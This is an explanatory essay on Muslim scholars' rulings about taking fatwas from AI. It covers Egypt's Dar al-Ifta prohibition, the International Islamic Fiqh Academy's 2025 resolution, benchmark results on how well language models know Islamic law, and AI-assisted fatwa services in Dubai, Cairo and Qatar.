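# Muslim scholars on AI fatwas and the Islamic ethics of artificial intelligence

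## What a fatwa is and how Islamic law classes AI

Muslim scholars and religious authorities face two questions about artificial intelligence (AI). The first is whether a believer may take a religious ruling from a machine. The second is whether the AI systems Muslims use should follow values drawn from Islam or standards meant to serve people of every faith and none. Both matter in practice because Islamic law extends well beyond the courts to worship, diet, marriage and contracts, and many Muslims now ask chatbots about these things. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models know Islamic law, refers to millions of Muslims doing so.

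*Artificial Intelligence on Sunni Islam's Fatwa Issuance in Dubai and Egypt* (Tsourlaki, 2022) defines a fatwa as a non-binding legal opinion from a Muslim scholar called a mufti, who gives it on his own initiative or in answer to a lay believer's question. Issuing fatwas is called ifta. Courts do not enforce fatwas as such, and a questioner who doubts one can ask another mufti. But governments sometimes turn fatwas into policy. Tsourlaki notes that in Egypt they have influenced the rules on inheritance and marriage.

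### From a question to a fatwa

Suppose a woman in Cairo owns gold bangles and wants to know whether she owes zakat on them. Zakat is the compulsory annual payment that Muslims make on certain kinds of property, for charitable and religious purposes. The woman is the questioner (in Arabic, *mustafti*). Before answering yes or no, a careful mufti would probably ask how much gold she has, whether she has owned it for a full lunar year, and whether she wears it or bought it as savings.

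The mufti needs fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, to make use of her replies. Muslims regard the sharia as divine and unchanging, whereas fiqh is the human effort to work out what the sharia requires, so jurists can get it wrong. They rely mainly on the Qur'an, the Sunnah (the example of the Prophet Muhammad), scholarly consensus and reasoning by analogy. Jurists broadly agree that someone who keeps more than roughly 85 grams of gold as wealth must pay 2.5 percent a year, but they disagree about jewellery.

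Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and each has its own method for reading the sources. Hanafi jurists regard gold as wealth by its nature, so the woman owes zakat on her bangles even if she wears them every day. The prevailing view in the other three schools treats jewellery in ordinary use more like clothing or furniture, and exempts it. Elmahjub and colleagues point out that schools can reach different but valid rulings like these from identical texts, so anyone who grades an answer has to check whether it is consistent within its own school. They also cite the medieval jurist al-Nawawi, who expected a qualified jurist to know where legitimate disagreement lies. A mufti who told the woman flatly that she owed nothing, without mentioning the Hanafi view, would have given her a defensible but rather poor answer.

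Fatwas can differ even within one school of law. Caeiro writes in *Cyber-Muftis, Digital Fatwas, and the Ongoing Transformation of Religious Authority* that a fatwa responds to one person's query and varies with time, place, condition, intention and custom. A woman who bought gold bangles as a store of value, for example, may lose the zakat exemption she would have had if she had bought them as ornaments. Some jurists also withdraw the exemption when she owns far more gold than women in her society ordinarily wear. Her neighbour, with the same weight of gold, might therefore receive a different fatwa from the same mufti, and both fatwas could be right. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya treated a failure to understand context as an error in its own right.

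So far the mufti has been applying established positions. Now suppose the woman also owns a few grams of gold through an app and has never seen the metal. No classical manual covers this, so the mufti has to decide whether her holding is more like coins in a purse or a debt that somebody owes her, and then reason from there to a ruling. This is ijtihad, a jurist's own reasoning from the sources on a matter that they do not settle.

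Muslim scholars have long disagreed about how much ijtihad, or independent reasoning, a mufti should do. According to Tsourlaki, many scholars between the eighth and eleventh centuries thought that nobody could be a mufti without the capacity for it. By the middle of the thirteenth century the requirement had lost its importance, and in the fourteenth some scholars even thought ijtihad undesirable. Scholarly consensus also limited what a mufti could rule. In 1327 other Sunni scholars attacked the jurist Ibn Taymiyya for a fatwa on divorce, and he spent almost a year in prison for it. The consensus was that a husband who pronounces divorce three times in one sitting has pronounced it three times, but Ibn Taymiyya held that this counts as only one pronouncement, which is not enough to end the marriage for good.

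Tsourlaki argues that such pressure led muftis to make a habit of repeating older fatwas, and that this habit helped AI enter the field. The argument has some merit for routine questions, where a system that looks up a stored answer may do much the same as a cautious mufti. It does not apply to the gold on the phone, for which there may be no older fatwa to look up.

Muslim scholars developed a literature, *adab al-mufti*, on the learning and character a mufti needs. The eleventh-century jurist Ibn 'Abd al-Barr, whom Elmahjub and colleagues cite, required moral integrity and a commitment to justice as well as knowledge of the law. Today muftis train in jurisprudence and some hold state appointments, but the older system of continuous assessment by senior scholars has weakened. Tsourlaki describes many self-appointed muftis on television, YouTube and Facebook, along with prayer leaders who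 issue fatwas without the training. In her survey of 55 English-speaking Sunni Facebook users, ten percent got their fatwas from a local imam, though the sample is far too small to show how common the practice is. Credentials don't guarantee sound fatwas either. In 2007 the head of the hadith department at al-Azhar University suggested in a fatwa that women breastfeed male colleagues so that the two could be alone together at work, and he had to retract it.

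Muftis gave bad fatwas before chatbots existed, and they already had trouble answering questions from a distance. Caeiro observes that a mufti who answers over the internet can hardly study the questioner's motives and expectations as he would face to face, and may not know the social practices behind a question from another country. This complicates any comparison between AI and human muftis. AI can be compared with the scholar who sits with the woman and asks about her bangles, or with the scholar who receives two lines through a web form, who is the realistic alternative for many Muslims.

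### Who has authority

Sunni Islam has no single authority whose opinion settles a question for everyone. Various bodies claim overlapping authority, and several have taken a position on AI or built services with it. Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's state fatwa institution, forbids Muslims to rely on AI for a ruling. Al-Azhar, the historic mosque and university in Cairo, is separate from Dar al-Ifta and has its own fatwa centre. Dubai's Islamic Affairs and Charitable Activities Department, part of the emirate's government, offers religious guidance among many other public services. The UAE Council for Fatwa, which the federal cabinet approved in 2017, is the body responsible for issuing fatwas at the national level.

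The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is an organ of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of 57 states, most of them with Muslim majorities. It brings jurists and outside experts together for collective ijtihad, in which they try to reach a common position on new problems. In a speech published in the Academy's *Academy News Issue N56* (2025), its president, Saleh bin Humaid, called it the principal sharia reference for those states. A resolution on Islamic finance in the following month's bulletin, *Academy News* (2025), goes further and declares the Academy's resolutions a supreme reference for Muslim communities worldwide. Both statements are the Academy's own account of its rank. Its resolutions carry considerable prestige, and banks and legislators consult them, but national fatwa bodies continue to issue their own opinions.

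Shia Islam organizes religious authority differently, and Tsourlaki warns against mistaking Sunni practice for the whole of Islam. In the largest Shia branch, the Twelvers, a believer without advanced training chooses a senior jurist, called a *marja*, and treats his rulings as binding. Such a believer would first have to check whether a chatbot's answer matches that jurist's rulings.

### Permissible by default

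The Academy took up AI at its 26th session, in Doha from 4 to 8 May 2025. More than 230 scholars and experts attended. ICESCO (2025), the Islamic world's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, listed 33 research papers on AI for the session. The result was the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it the Academy's Council describes AI as a modern technology of programs and machines that simulate human intelligence, with many benefits and some potential harms. The Council then holds that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

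1. The purpose of its creation, its use, its funding and its outcomes must all be lawful.
2. It has to be of benefit and to keep harm away.
3. It may not insult or abuse any belief, any religion or the symbols of a religion.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

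The Council recommends a study of whether Islamic law can grant AI legal personality. It also recommends specialised symposiums on AI, its development and its ethical implications.

Islamic law ordinarily starts by presuming that something new is permissible. IslamOnline's *مؤتمر مجمع الفقه الإسلامي بالدوحة.. الذكاء الاصطناعي وحماية الطفولة على طاولة العلماء*, an Arabic summary of the papers that scholars submitted to the session, gives one account of the reasoning: where revelation has no text on a matter, jurists presume that it remains permissible. The Council used nearly the same formula at Doha for digital games. AI therefore has no special status in Islamic law. It is treated as a tool, and jurists mainly judge how people use it. The scholars who submitted papers agreed that AI can fall under any of the law's five classes (obligatory, recommended, permissible, disliked and forbidden),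 depending on its content and what it is a means to. On that view, the same language model might be lawful for translating a contract and unlawful for forging one.

The conditions are broad, and the resolution names nobody to decide whether a given system meets them. The third condition covers religions in general, not only Islam. The Council also records that it had reviewed the Riyadh Charter, an ethical code for AI in the Islamic world.

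The recommendation on legal personality reflects a disagreement in the papers. According to IslamOnline, most of the scholars held that only human beings have legal capacity, because God's commands address only them. They gave intelligent machines, even autonomous ones, the same legal position as animals. Others would grant AI a capacity like that of a company, or sometimes a natural person, because it can make decisions without human intervention. Some of these scholars looked to the classical rules on slaves for a way to keep AI tied to a responsible human. One scholar proposed a new kind of legal personality. *A Jurisprudential Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Islam*, a later review of the 33 papers by Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues, also found that most opposed recognising AI as a legal subject.

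The English text of Resolution 258 does not address fatwas. The versions on the Academy's website and in its June 2025 bulletin have the same six conditions and two recommendations, and neither mentions muftis or religious rulings by machine. Yet Elmahjub and colleagues say the Academy holds that qualified Islamic scholars must vet whatever AI produces on religious matters. They cite an Academy news item about the second day of the session, when the scholars were still debating AI. The Qatari newspaper The Peninsula reported that the resolutions would come at the closing session. The vetting requirement therefore probably comes from the debate, in which case it lacks the standing of a resolution.

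The Academy's news summaries do not always match what its Council adopted. According to the foreword to the June bulletin, the Council issued rulings on third-party payment of interest on loans, but the resolution on that subject, a few pages later, postpones the matter for further study.

The papers themselves did discuss fatwas, and IslamOnline reports no disagreement among them on the subject. The writers all distinguished between a machine that issues fatwas by itself and one that works under human supervision, and they gave two reasons against a machine issuing them by itself. The first is that a fatwa depends on the questioner's time, place, circumstances, means and customs, and AI cannot work out how a rule applies to them. The second is that only a *mukallaf*, a person accountable before God for what he does, can meet the conditions for being a mufti. A better system might weaken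 the first objection, for instance by asking the woman with the bangles the right questions, but greater accuracy would not affect the second.

The writers agreed that AI may collect, store and classify material for fatwas under human supervision. One of them did not rule out that a "robot mufti" might some day be an active member of a fiqh academy. The writers set a similar limit for courts, where AI may help a judge with paperwork and checking documents but may not be the judge.

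It is not clear why the Council left all this out of the resolution, since it did mention legal personality, on which the papers disagreed far more. A jurist could still build a case from what the Council adopted. A false ruling that invalidates someone's worship is a harm under the second condition, and an app that hides where its answers come from fails the sixth. At the same session, the Council restricted one form of legal reasoning, the presumption that an earlier ruling continues, to people qualified for ijtihad. But the Council did not make this argument itself, so a Muslim who wants an explicit answer on whether to take a fatwa from a machine has to turn to the national fatwa bodies. Egypt's has given one of the strictest answers.

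## Why Egypt's religious authorities forbid relying on AI for a ruling

On 22 September 2025 Nazir Ayyad, Egypt's Grand Mufti and the head of Dar al-Ifta, ruled in fatwa no. 8784 that Muslims may not rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa. He was answering someone who said they often asked several such applications religious questions. Dar al-Ifta published the reply in Arabic as *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء* and in English as *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*.

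### How Ayyad reaches the ruling

Ayyad starts by permitting AI. He cites a verse in which God places everything in the heavens and on earth at humanity's service (Qur'an 45:13) and a hadith (a report of the Prophet's words) that God pardons whatever He has left unmentioned. This is the same presumption of permissibility that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy applied at Doha.

Ayyad next cites the thirteenth-century jurist al-Izz ibn Abd al-Salam's maxim that a means takes the same ruling as the goal it serves. AI can therefore fall under any of the law's five classes, as the scholars at Doha also held. The maxim alone cannot justify a prohibition here, because finding out what God requires is a good goal. Ayyad still has to show that AI fails to help the questioner achieve it.

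Ayyad draws on two thirteenth-century jurists to describe what a mufti is. Al-Nawawi called the mufti an heir of the prophets and passed on the saying that a mufti signs on God's behalf. Ibn al-Salah required a mufti to be a Muslim who is legally accountable for his acts, honest, upright, of sound mind, vigilant and able to derive rulings. Under these conditions, nobody may rely on a person who lacks these qualities, even one capable of ijtihad.

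That last condition means that skill cannot make up for missing character. On a plain reading, it rules out every machine, however accurate. Ayyad also criticizes AI's performance, writing that experience has shown its answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings. He adds that the applications follow no sound method for deriving rulings, lack knowledge of the authoritative sources and cannot assess the information they start from.

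For his final argument, Ayyad quotes al-Qarafi, a Maliki jurist of the same century, who held that applying a ruling based on custom after the custom has changed is contrary to consensus. Rulings on divorce can also depend on time and place. Most classical manuals follow the consensus on triple divorce that Ibn Taymiyya rejected, but since 1929 Egyptian law has counted the three pronouncements as one. An Egyptian couple who relied on a chatbot's summary of the manuals could believe that their marriage was over for good when the law still allowed the husband to take his wife back.

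In the conclusion, Ayyad grants that some applications have reached expert level at certain tasks, though in fields far from fatwas. He writes in the Arabic text that no programs *so far* match the flexibility of a human with the full tools of ifta, and the English version refers to "current applications", so part of the prohibition depends on the state of the technology. Ayyad also cites the maxim that a ruling holds only as long as its effective cause does. The prohibition should therefore lapse once a program acquires a mufti's skill, if the lack of that skill is the cause, but it will never lapse if the cause is that a program cannot be an accountable Muslim. The fatwa supports both readings, and Ayyad does not choose between them.

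### Later statements and what stays allowed

Aaj TV's *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reported on 28 January that Dar al-Ifta had also declared it impermissible to use ChatGPT and similar applications to interpret the Qur'an. The fuller summary in Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* shows that the ruling is narrower than either headline suggests, because it forbids relying on AI interpretations "independently or entirely". A reader who asks a chatbot about a verse and then checks the answer in a recognised commentary would seem to be within the rules.

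The reasons for this ruling are partly technical. Models mix material in different languages and from conflicting methods of interpretation, and some of it comes from unqualified or distorted sources. Dar al-Ifta also objects that no specialists oversee the output. A committee of scholars could provide that oversight even if the model didn't improve.

Egyptian officials have repeatedly warned against relying on AI for religious rulings, probably because people keep asking it for them. In July 2026 the newspaper Shorouk reported that a senior fatwa official said nobody may rely on AI "independently" to interpret the Qur'an. On 14 November the newspaper Youm7 reported that Dar al-Ifta called using AI for interpretation, fatwas and the meaning of dreams "rejected behaviour". On 1 December, according to Shorouk, the secretary-general of the Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs, a state body attached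 to the ministry of religious endowments, said that AI tools are neither an approved religious reference nor a standard for judging what Islamic law requires.

Egypt's religious authorities are not hostile to AI in general. On 12 and 13 August 2025, less than six weeks before the fatwa, Ayyad presided over a conference in Cairo on training muftis in the age of AI, with delegations from more than 80 countries. Its closing statement, Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt's Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference*, encourages scholars to develop applications that find reliable sources and help them derive rulings. It also recommends that muftis learn to work with AI as part of their training, and calls for AI tools that would make sound fatwas available in many languages. It warns the public against seeking answers from AI applications "not subject to review and evaluation"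 and directs people to accredited institutions.

So the delegates' main test was whether qualified people check the answers. The test is reasonable, but it favours the institutions that proposed it. In the same statement, the delegates call official fatwa bodies a shield that protects the sharia from erroneous fatwas. Institutions that see themselves this way have an interest in finding their unsupervised competitors unreliable, which is one reason to look at independent measurements.

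In *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ayyad (2025) allows scholars to use AI to search databases of jurisprudence, sort large bodies of literature and detect extremist material online. In *Resolving Family Issues*, he also allows ordinary believers to use it to find sources, learn basic concepts, compare scholarly opinions and prepare a question for a scholar. He writes that a teenager who asks a chatbot about religion is not necessarily doing anything wrong. In July 2026, the newspaper El Watan reported that a Dar al-Ifta official had similarly permitted students to use AI as an aid in their schoolwork, but not as a replacement for their own effort. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from the Malaysian university UMK, likewise accepts AI as support for a mufti but never as his replacement.

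The woman with the gold bangles is therefore allowed to ask a chatbot how the four schools treat jewellery, but not to rely on its answer to decide that she owes no zakat. The distinction is clear in principle, but I doubt that many people will write to a mufti once a chatbot has given them a confident reply.

The article on family disputes explains why Ayyad thinks that second step matters. If a chatbot tells someone that their divorce has taken effect or their marriage is invalid, they may act on it the same day. Years of quarrels or money trouble may lie behind the question, and the couple may need mediation more than a ruling. The Qur'an (4:35) recommends an arbiter from each spouse's family. Ayyad also argues, more directly than in the fatwa, that being able to produce an answer does not give AI the authority to issue a fatwa, because it does not bear a mufti's responsibility.

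Mustafa Abdel Karim, a member of the Grand Mufti's senior advisory committee, warned on television in July 2026 that AI models attribute opinions to scholars who never held them, the news site Veto reported. He argued that even a model that reported every jurist's opinion correctly would not be fit to choose between them, because the choice depends on the questioner's circumstances. He compared muftis to doctors, saying that people don't go to non-specialists about their bodies and shouldn't about their religion. The comparison is a little awkward for his side, since Ayyad's fatwa lists medical diagnosis among the ordinary uses of AI.

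### How well models know Islamic law

Ayyad appeals to experience and gives no figures, but researchers had published some shortly before his fatwa. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiqhQA, a test based on the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, an established reference work on the positions of the four Sunni schools. The test has 120 questions on worship, charity, and marriage and divorce. Each is in Arabic and English and has a separate answer for each school, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four smaller ones, including Fanar and Allam, which were designed for Arabic and English.

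One of the questions is about the ruling on a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Jurists disagree about the precedent of the Prophet praying from far away for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. Abu Hanifa and Malik treated this as a privilege of the Prophet alone, so the Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that the prayer is not prescribed. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that the prayer is prescribed, citing two authentic hadiths and demanding evidence from anyone who called it a special privilege.

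A model that answers "yes, it is prescribed" for every school, citing the story of the Najashi, is right for the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools and wrong for the other two, even though its source is genuine. The grader compares each reply with the encyclopedia's answer for that school, marks it correct or incorrect, and rates how closely the two match on a scale from one to three.

A mufti might also ask which school the family follows and whether anyone prayed over the uncle in Canada, since some jurists allow the prayer in absence only if nobody did. Atif and colleagues deliberately leave this step out because they test the schools' settled positions, not fatwas fitted to a person. A model could therefore score high on FiqhQA without being able to advise the family.

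Even so, the best model, GPT-4o, scored only 46 percent in English and 28 percent in Arabic, according to the summary by Elmahjub and colleagues. Every model did worse in Arabic, the language of the encyclopedia and of most Egyptians who would ask for a ruling. GPT-4o also scored 56 percent on Hanafi rulings but 37 percent on Maliki ones, a gap that Elmahjub and colleagues tentatively attribute to training data from sites such as IslamQA.org. It would therefore have served a Muslim in Morocco or Upper Egypt, where the Maliki school is strong, worse than one in Turkey.

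These figures are rough. GPT-4o generated the question-answer pairs from the encyclopedia, translated them into English and graded the replies, including its own. People checked the pairs and a sample of the grades. In Arabic, their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.68 on a scale where 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and the human graders agreed with each other hardly any better. I trust the large gap between English and Arabic more than the exact Arabic score.

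Atif and colleagues also measured abstention, meaning whether a model declines to answer when it is not reliable enough. They quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. On a tenth of the questions, they told the models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and threatened them with jail for mistakes. Gemini abstained in about 90 percent of cases, answered correctly in roughly nine percent, and was wrong in one percent. GPT-4o abstained less and made more confident errors. Abstaining as often as Gemini did would protect questioners from bad rulings but leave most of them without an answer.

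*IslamicLegalBench*, a broader test by Elmahjub and colleagues, has 718 items that draw on 38 legal texts from seven schools, three of them Shia. The items range from simple recall to reasoning by analogy. The best of nine models answered 67.65 percent correctly and hallucinated, producing plausible but false or invented content, in 21.25 percent of cases. Several others scored below 35 percent, with hallucination rates above 55 percent.

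The models performed worst on tasks of medium difficulty. When they had to list the conditions of a contract or put together the articles of a legal code, hallucination reached 73 percent. They did better on tasks that an expert would consider harder, such as identifying the reason behind a rule. Elmahjub and colleagues explain that a list requires the exact text, whereas a model can produce an argument from general knowledge and fluent prose. If they are right, lay readers are likely to be most impressed by answers in which the model's knowledge of the texts is hardest to check.

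The benchmark also contains questions with false premises. Suppose the woman with the bangles asks, "Since all four schools exempt everyday jewellery, do I need to keep a record of its weight?" The Hanafi school does not exempt it, and a competent mufti would correct her first. Six of the nine models accepted the benchmark's false premises more than 40 percent of the time, and the worst did so 86.27 percent of the time. Showing the models a few worked examples beforehand made them slightly more likely to do so. These results support Ayyad's complaint that the applications cannot assess the information they start from.

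Models do much better at inheritance. The QIAS 2025 task consists of about 22,000 multiple-choice questions derived from 32,000 fatwas and verified by inheritance experts. Elmahjub and colleagues report that models can reach high accuracy on it, which they attribute to the subject's rigid structure. Once someone has identified the heirs and paid the debts, dividing the estate is arithmetic. If a man dies leaving a wife, a son and a daughter, the wife takes an eighth and the son gets twice the daughter's share of the rest, so out of 24 parts the wife gets 3, the son 14 and the daughter 7.

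All these results concern models that are now old. OpenAI and Google have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash several times, and *IslamicLegalBench*, from February 2026, tested models without letting them look anything up. The scores support what Ayyad wrote about AI in September 2025, but the models that Egyptians use at the end of 2026 may do better, a possibility he allowed for by writing "so far."

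### Which objections a better model would answer

Invented sources are the easiest problem to fix, because a program can compare every quotation with the original before it shows an answer. Searching a database first does not eliminate the problem, however. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier test of commercial tools for lawyers that work this way. One hallucinated in 17 percent of its answers and another in 33 percent, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without such a database. The best reply to the objection that AI invents sources is that human muftis also misremember and misquote. A fair comparison would require giving muftis the same tests to find their error rate.

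Models should also confuse the schools less often over time. Ayyad worries that a model will combine opinions into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would accept, which can happen even when it reports each opinion accurately. Hanafi jurists let an adult woman marry without a guardian but require witnesses to the contract. Maliki jurists require the guardian but allow the witnesses to come later. A couple who took the lenient half of each rule would have a contract with neither guardian nor witnesses, which both schools reject. A good model could catch this error and set out the four schools' positions side by side more fully than many local imams could. Researchers can test for such errors school by school, so developers can work on them.

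AI's ignorance of the questioner's situation is harder to overcome. A chatbot can ask how much gold the woman owns and why she bought it, and can keep asking for as long as necessary. *Fatwā and AI*, a review of the literature, counts access and the capacity to handle many questions among AI's advantages, particularly in remote areas, but faults its lack of empathy. A model that asks follow-up questions may well learn more than a mufti who receives only a two-line web form. In a marital dispute, though, the model gets only one spouse's account, while a mufti can ask to see the other spouse or send the couple to mediators. Better models would therefore reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

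A more accurate program would still not meet the remaining conditions, which are sincere intention, moral character and answerability before God. The strongest reply is that a believer can treat the program like a printed collection of fatwas rather than as a mufti. Such a book doesn't need to be pious, because the scholars who wrote the fatwas are responsible for them. I think this reply works when a program passes on a scholar's fatwa unchanged and the questioner's case is the same. It fails when the program composes a new answer or chooses between two conflicting fatwas, because no accountable person has made the judgement. A mufti could take responsibility by reviewing the answer and issuing it as his own. Ayyad's prohibition allows this, which matters for al-Azhar's planned AI fatwa system and the services in Qatar.

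## Fatwa services that use AI under official control in Dubai, Cairo and Qatar

Official fatwa bodies get more questions than their muftis can comfortably answer. According to Tsourlaki, Al-Azhar's fatwa centre received more than 677,000 requests by telephone and online in 2019, or about 1,850 a day. She also cites Egyptian computer scientists who found that heavy demand had led Dar al-Ifta to issue fatwas from scholars without the proper qualifications. Dubai's Islamic Affairs and Charitable Activities Department (IACAD) was receiving around 130,000 requests a year when it launched an AI service in 2019.

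People who can't reach a mufti may well ask a general chatbot, which can confuse the schools of law or accept a false premise. A retrieval service, which matches the question to a stored fatwa written by a scholar, is safer because it can't invent a fatwa, though it can pick the wrong one, and because an institution takes responsibility for every answer. *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*, which Dar al-Ifta published before its fatwa against relying on AI applications, makes a similar case for Muslims in non-Muslim societies. It calls bridging classical scholarship and modern technology "an essential service".

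### Dubai's Virtual Ifta

On 29 October 2019 IACAD launched Virtual Ifta, a chat service on its website in Arabic and English, and advertised it as the first of its kind in the world. Users first chose one of four topics: prayer, zakat, purity or worship. If they asked about anything else, the program replied that it was not trained for that. After they chose a topic, a notice warned them that answers were "generated automatically using AI technology" and might contain errors. As a user typed a question, such as whether a traveller could combine the noon and afternoon prayers, the program showed model questions that shared words with it. The user picked the closest one, and the program repeated it and displayed the fatwa stored with it.

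At first, the service could not answer questions on every topic in its menu. The Financial Express' *Dubai launches world’s first fatwa service using artificial intelligence* reported that the service could answer only around 205 questions, all about prayer. IACAD planned to add other topics, such as fasting, and to offer the service on WhatsApp.

Mohamad Al Kobaisi, a senior mufti at IACAD, said that the assistant would not respond unless it was 85 percent sure about the question. Al Bawaba's *Virtual Mufti to Tell You What's Haram and Halal Now in Dubai* (2019) quotes him as saying that below this level it would offer similar questions or prompt the user to rephrase. Declining to answer in such cases was useful, but the percentage measured only whether the program had correctly identified the question. A question from a man planning to stay abroad for a month could match "May a traveller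 combine prayers?" almost perfectly and still get the wrong ruling, because the schools stop treating him as a traveller once he intends to stay beyond a set number of days.

AI therefore issued very little. Tsourlaki compares the service to the search engines of the late twentieth century. Al Kobaisi did say that AI had helped IACAD sort its fatwas and prepare concise answers, so it may have influenced the wording, but staff put those answers into the system. The notice about automatically generated answers misleadingly suggested that a computer was reasoning its way to a ruling. One mufti responded that "the end times are near", according to *Cyber-Sheikh*, an early report on the service from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

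IACAD had taken Virtual Ifta offline by March 2022 without publishing a reason. Tsourlaki asked for user numbers but got no reply, and inferred that few people had used the service. Pimentel, in *Chat GPMufti*, a later CSIS article, writes that the government dropped the service within two years as it turned to more business-oriented uses of AI. Both explanations may be right, but neither is based on a statement from IACAD. The service launched with about 205 answers, so it is unlikely to have saved the muftis much work.

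### What Dubai offers now

IACAD now answers most questions in Dubai by telephone. It gave more than 92,000 fatwas in the first half of 2026, over 86,000 of them through its free telephone line, according to Al Bayan's *"إسلامية دبي" تنجز أكثر من 92 ألف فتوى خلال النصف الأول* (2026). About 4,900 went out electronically, after an average wait of two and a half days. Muftis gave most of the rest at some 260 public sessions. A mufti on the telephone can ask a caller how long he is staying, which Virtual Ifta couldn't do.

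The total was nearly a third lower than a year earlier, when IACAD's *Dubai Islamic Affairs Issues Over 134,000 Fatwas in First Half of 2025* (2025) reported 134,807. Some questioners may have switched to chatbots, but IACAD may also have changed how it counts fatwas.

The public can no longer consult an AI mufti on IACAD's website. IACAD's *Request for Obtaining a Personal Fatwa* describes a process in which someone submits a question and staff review and answer it. In April 2025 IACAD (2025) announced an AI strategy for 2025 to 2027. The projects in the strategy document include a mosque operations centre and analysis of donor data, but no fatwa service.

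AI may instead be used internally. Alnada's *Dubai's Islamic Affairs Department Uses AI for Accurate Religious Guidance* describes a closed system that analyses past fatwas and approved sources from several schools of law, mainly to answer frequently asked questions. Muftis review the AI's answers and write new fatwas on issues that have not been addressed before. Specialists then audit the result, and a group of muftis discusses difficult cases. The source is thin, as it is an undated summary on a news site that seems to be from 2026.

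If the summary is accurate, IACAD gives AI a bigger part in writing answers than it did in 2019. But a mufti now reviews each draft before it reaches the questioner, which is compatible with Ayyad's fatwa. How well this review protects questioners depends on how carefully muftis read each draft, even when they have many to review in a day.

### Al-Azhar's three stages

Al-Azhar announced its own AI fatwa system on 1 January 2020, about two months after Dubai's launch. Egyptian researchers had been discussing the idea with religious scholars since 2013. Two employees of al-Azhar's fatwa centre described the plan to Tsourlaki in September 2020 and asked her not to name them.

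In the first stage, the centre collects existing fatwas and stores those it approves in a database. If it considers a fatwa deviant, a mufti writes a "corrective fatwa" to explain the errors, and the database offers the correction instead. In the second stage, the system matches a question to a stored fatwa and asks the questioner to confirm the match. The system works much as Virtual Ifta did but has no limit on topics. In the third stage, a mufti contacts the questioner to make sure that the fatwa met their needs.

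The third stage answers a serious objection to retrieval services, because a human hears about the questioner's circumstances. But it would also use up much of the labour that the system was meant to save. If each of 1,850 daily questioners needed a ten-minute conversation, the calls would take over 300 hours a day, which is full-time work for nearly 40 muftis. The questioner may also act on the stored fatwa before the mufti calls.

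To make these calls, the centre would have to keep people's contact details alongside their questions. The employees said it was already using AI to collect names, languages and previous requests. Alnada says that Dubai, by contrast, lets people submit questions without logging in. Some people would surely hesitate to ask about sex, debt or doubt if a state-linked institution kept the question with their phone number.

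Al-Azhar was still designing the system in March 2022. It is unclear whether it has ever opened.

### Live Fatwas and FatwaTok in Qatar

Qatar's ministry of Islamic affairs has run the website Islamweb for more than two decades and has built two AI services on the site's archive of several hundred thousand fatwas. It launched the first, Live Fatwas, on 8 September 2025. Qatar News Agency's *Ministry of Awqaf Launches "Live Fatwas" Service on Islamweb* reports that the service uses AI to give immediate results, subjects them to "strict scientific oversight" and puts users in direct contact with a team of scholars.

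It is unclear from the announcement whether the AI writes answers or only retrieves fatwas that scholars have already approved. If it writes answers that appear at once, scholars can check them only after the user has seen them. That arrangement would be much closer to the unsupervised chatbots that Ayyad warns against, at least until a scholar joined the conversation.

The ministry launched the FatwaTok app in March 2026. According to The Peninsula's *Awqaf Ministry launches AI-powered FatwaTok app* (2026), it uses semantic search, which looks for similar meanings as well as matching words. Such programs usually turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They then return the stored texts whose lists are closest to the question's.

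Suppose the woman with the gold bangles asks, "Do I owe anything on the bracelets I wear to work?" A program that matches words could miss a fatwa headed "Zakat on women's jewellery", whereas semantic search should find it. But semantic search might just as easily return a fatwa about gold bought as savings. The two questions are close in meaning, but three of the four schools generally give them opposite answers.

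FatwaTok also uses AI to summarise fatwas and turn them into audio. The Peninsula reports that every fatwa in the app has passed scholarly review, but does not mention any review of the summaries. If a summary said that everyday jewellery is exempt but left out the exception for unusually large amounts, the woman could get a wrong answer even though the fatwa itself was sound.

The app also has an endless feed, with recommendations based on what each user has looked at. The feed may introduce people to rulings they would never have searched for, but it separates fatwas even further from the individual questions that prompted them. Someone who lingers over lenient rulings might see more and more of them.

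### What one small survey found

Of the 55 people in Tsourlaki's survey, which began in August 2020, 53 (96.3 percent) said they would not trust a fatwa issued by a computer, but 19 of those 53 would apply one despite their doubts. Of the whole group, 54.5 percent searched for fatwas in online archives, where nobody asks about their circumstances.

Almost everyone (92.7 percent) thought it important to know whether a human or a computer had created a fatwa. If Dubai's muftis work from AI drafts, this is a good reason to tell questioners. Among the 39 people who explained their views at length, about 13 percent would accept an AI fatwa, some only on conditions such as human revision.

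The 55 respondents were Facebook users who spoke English daily and chose to respond, so the sample was not random. They also answered before ChatGPT existed. Their answers are weak evidence of what Muslims in Cairo or Doha think at the end of 2026. Even in a random sample of that size, the figure for online archives would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

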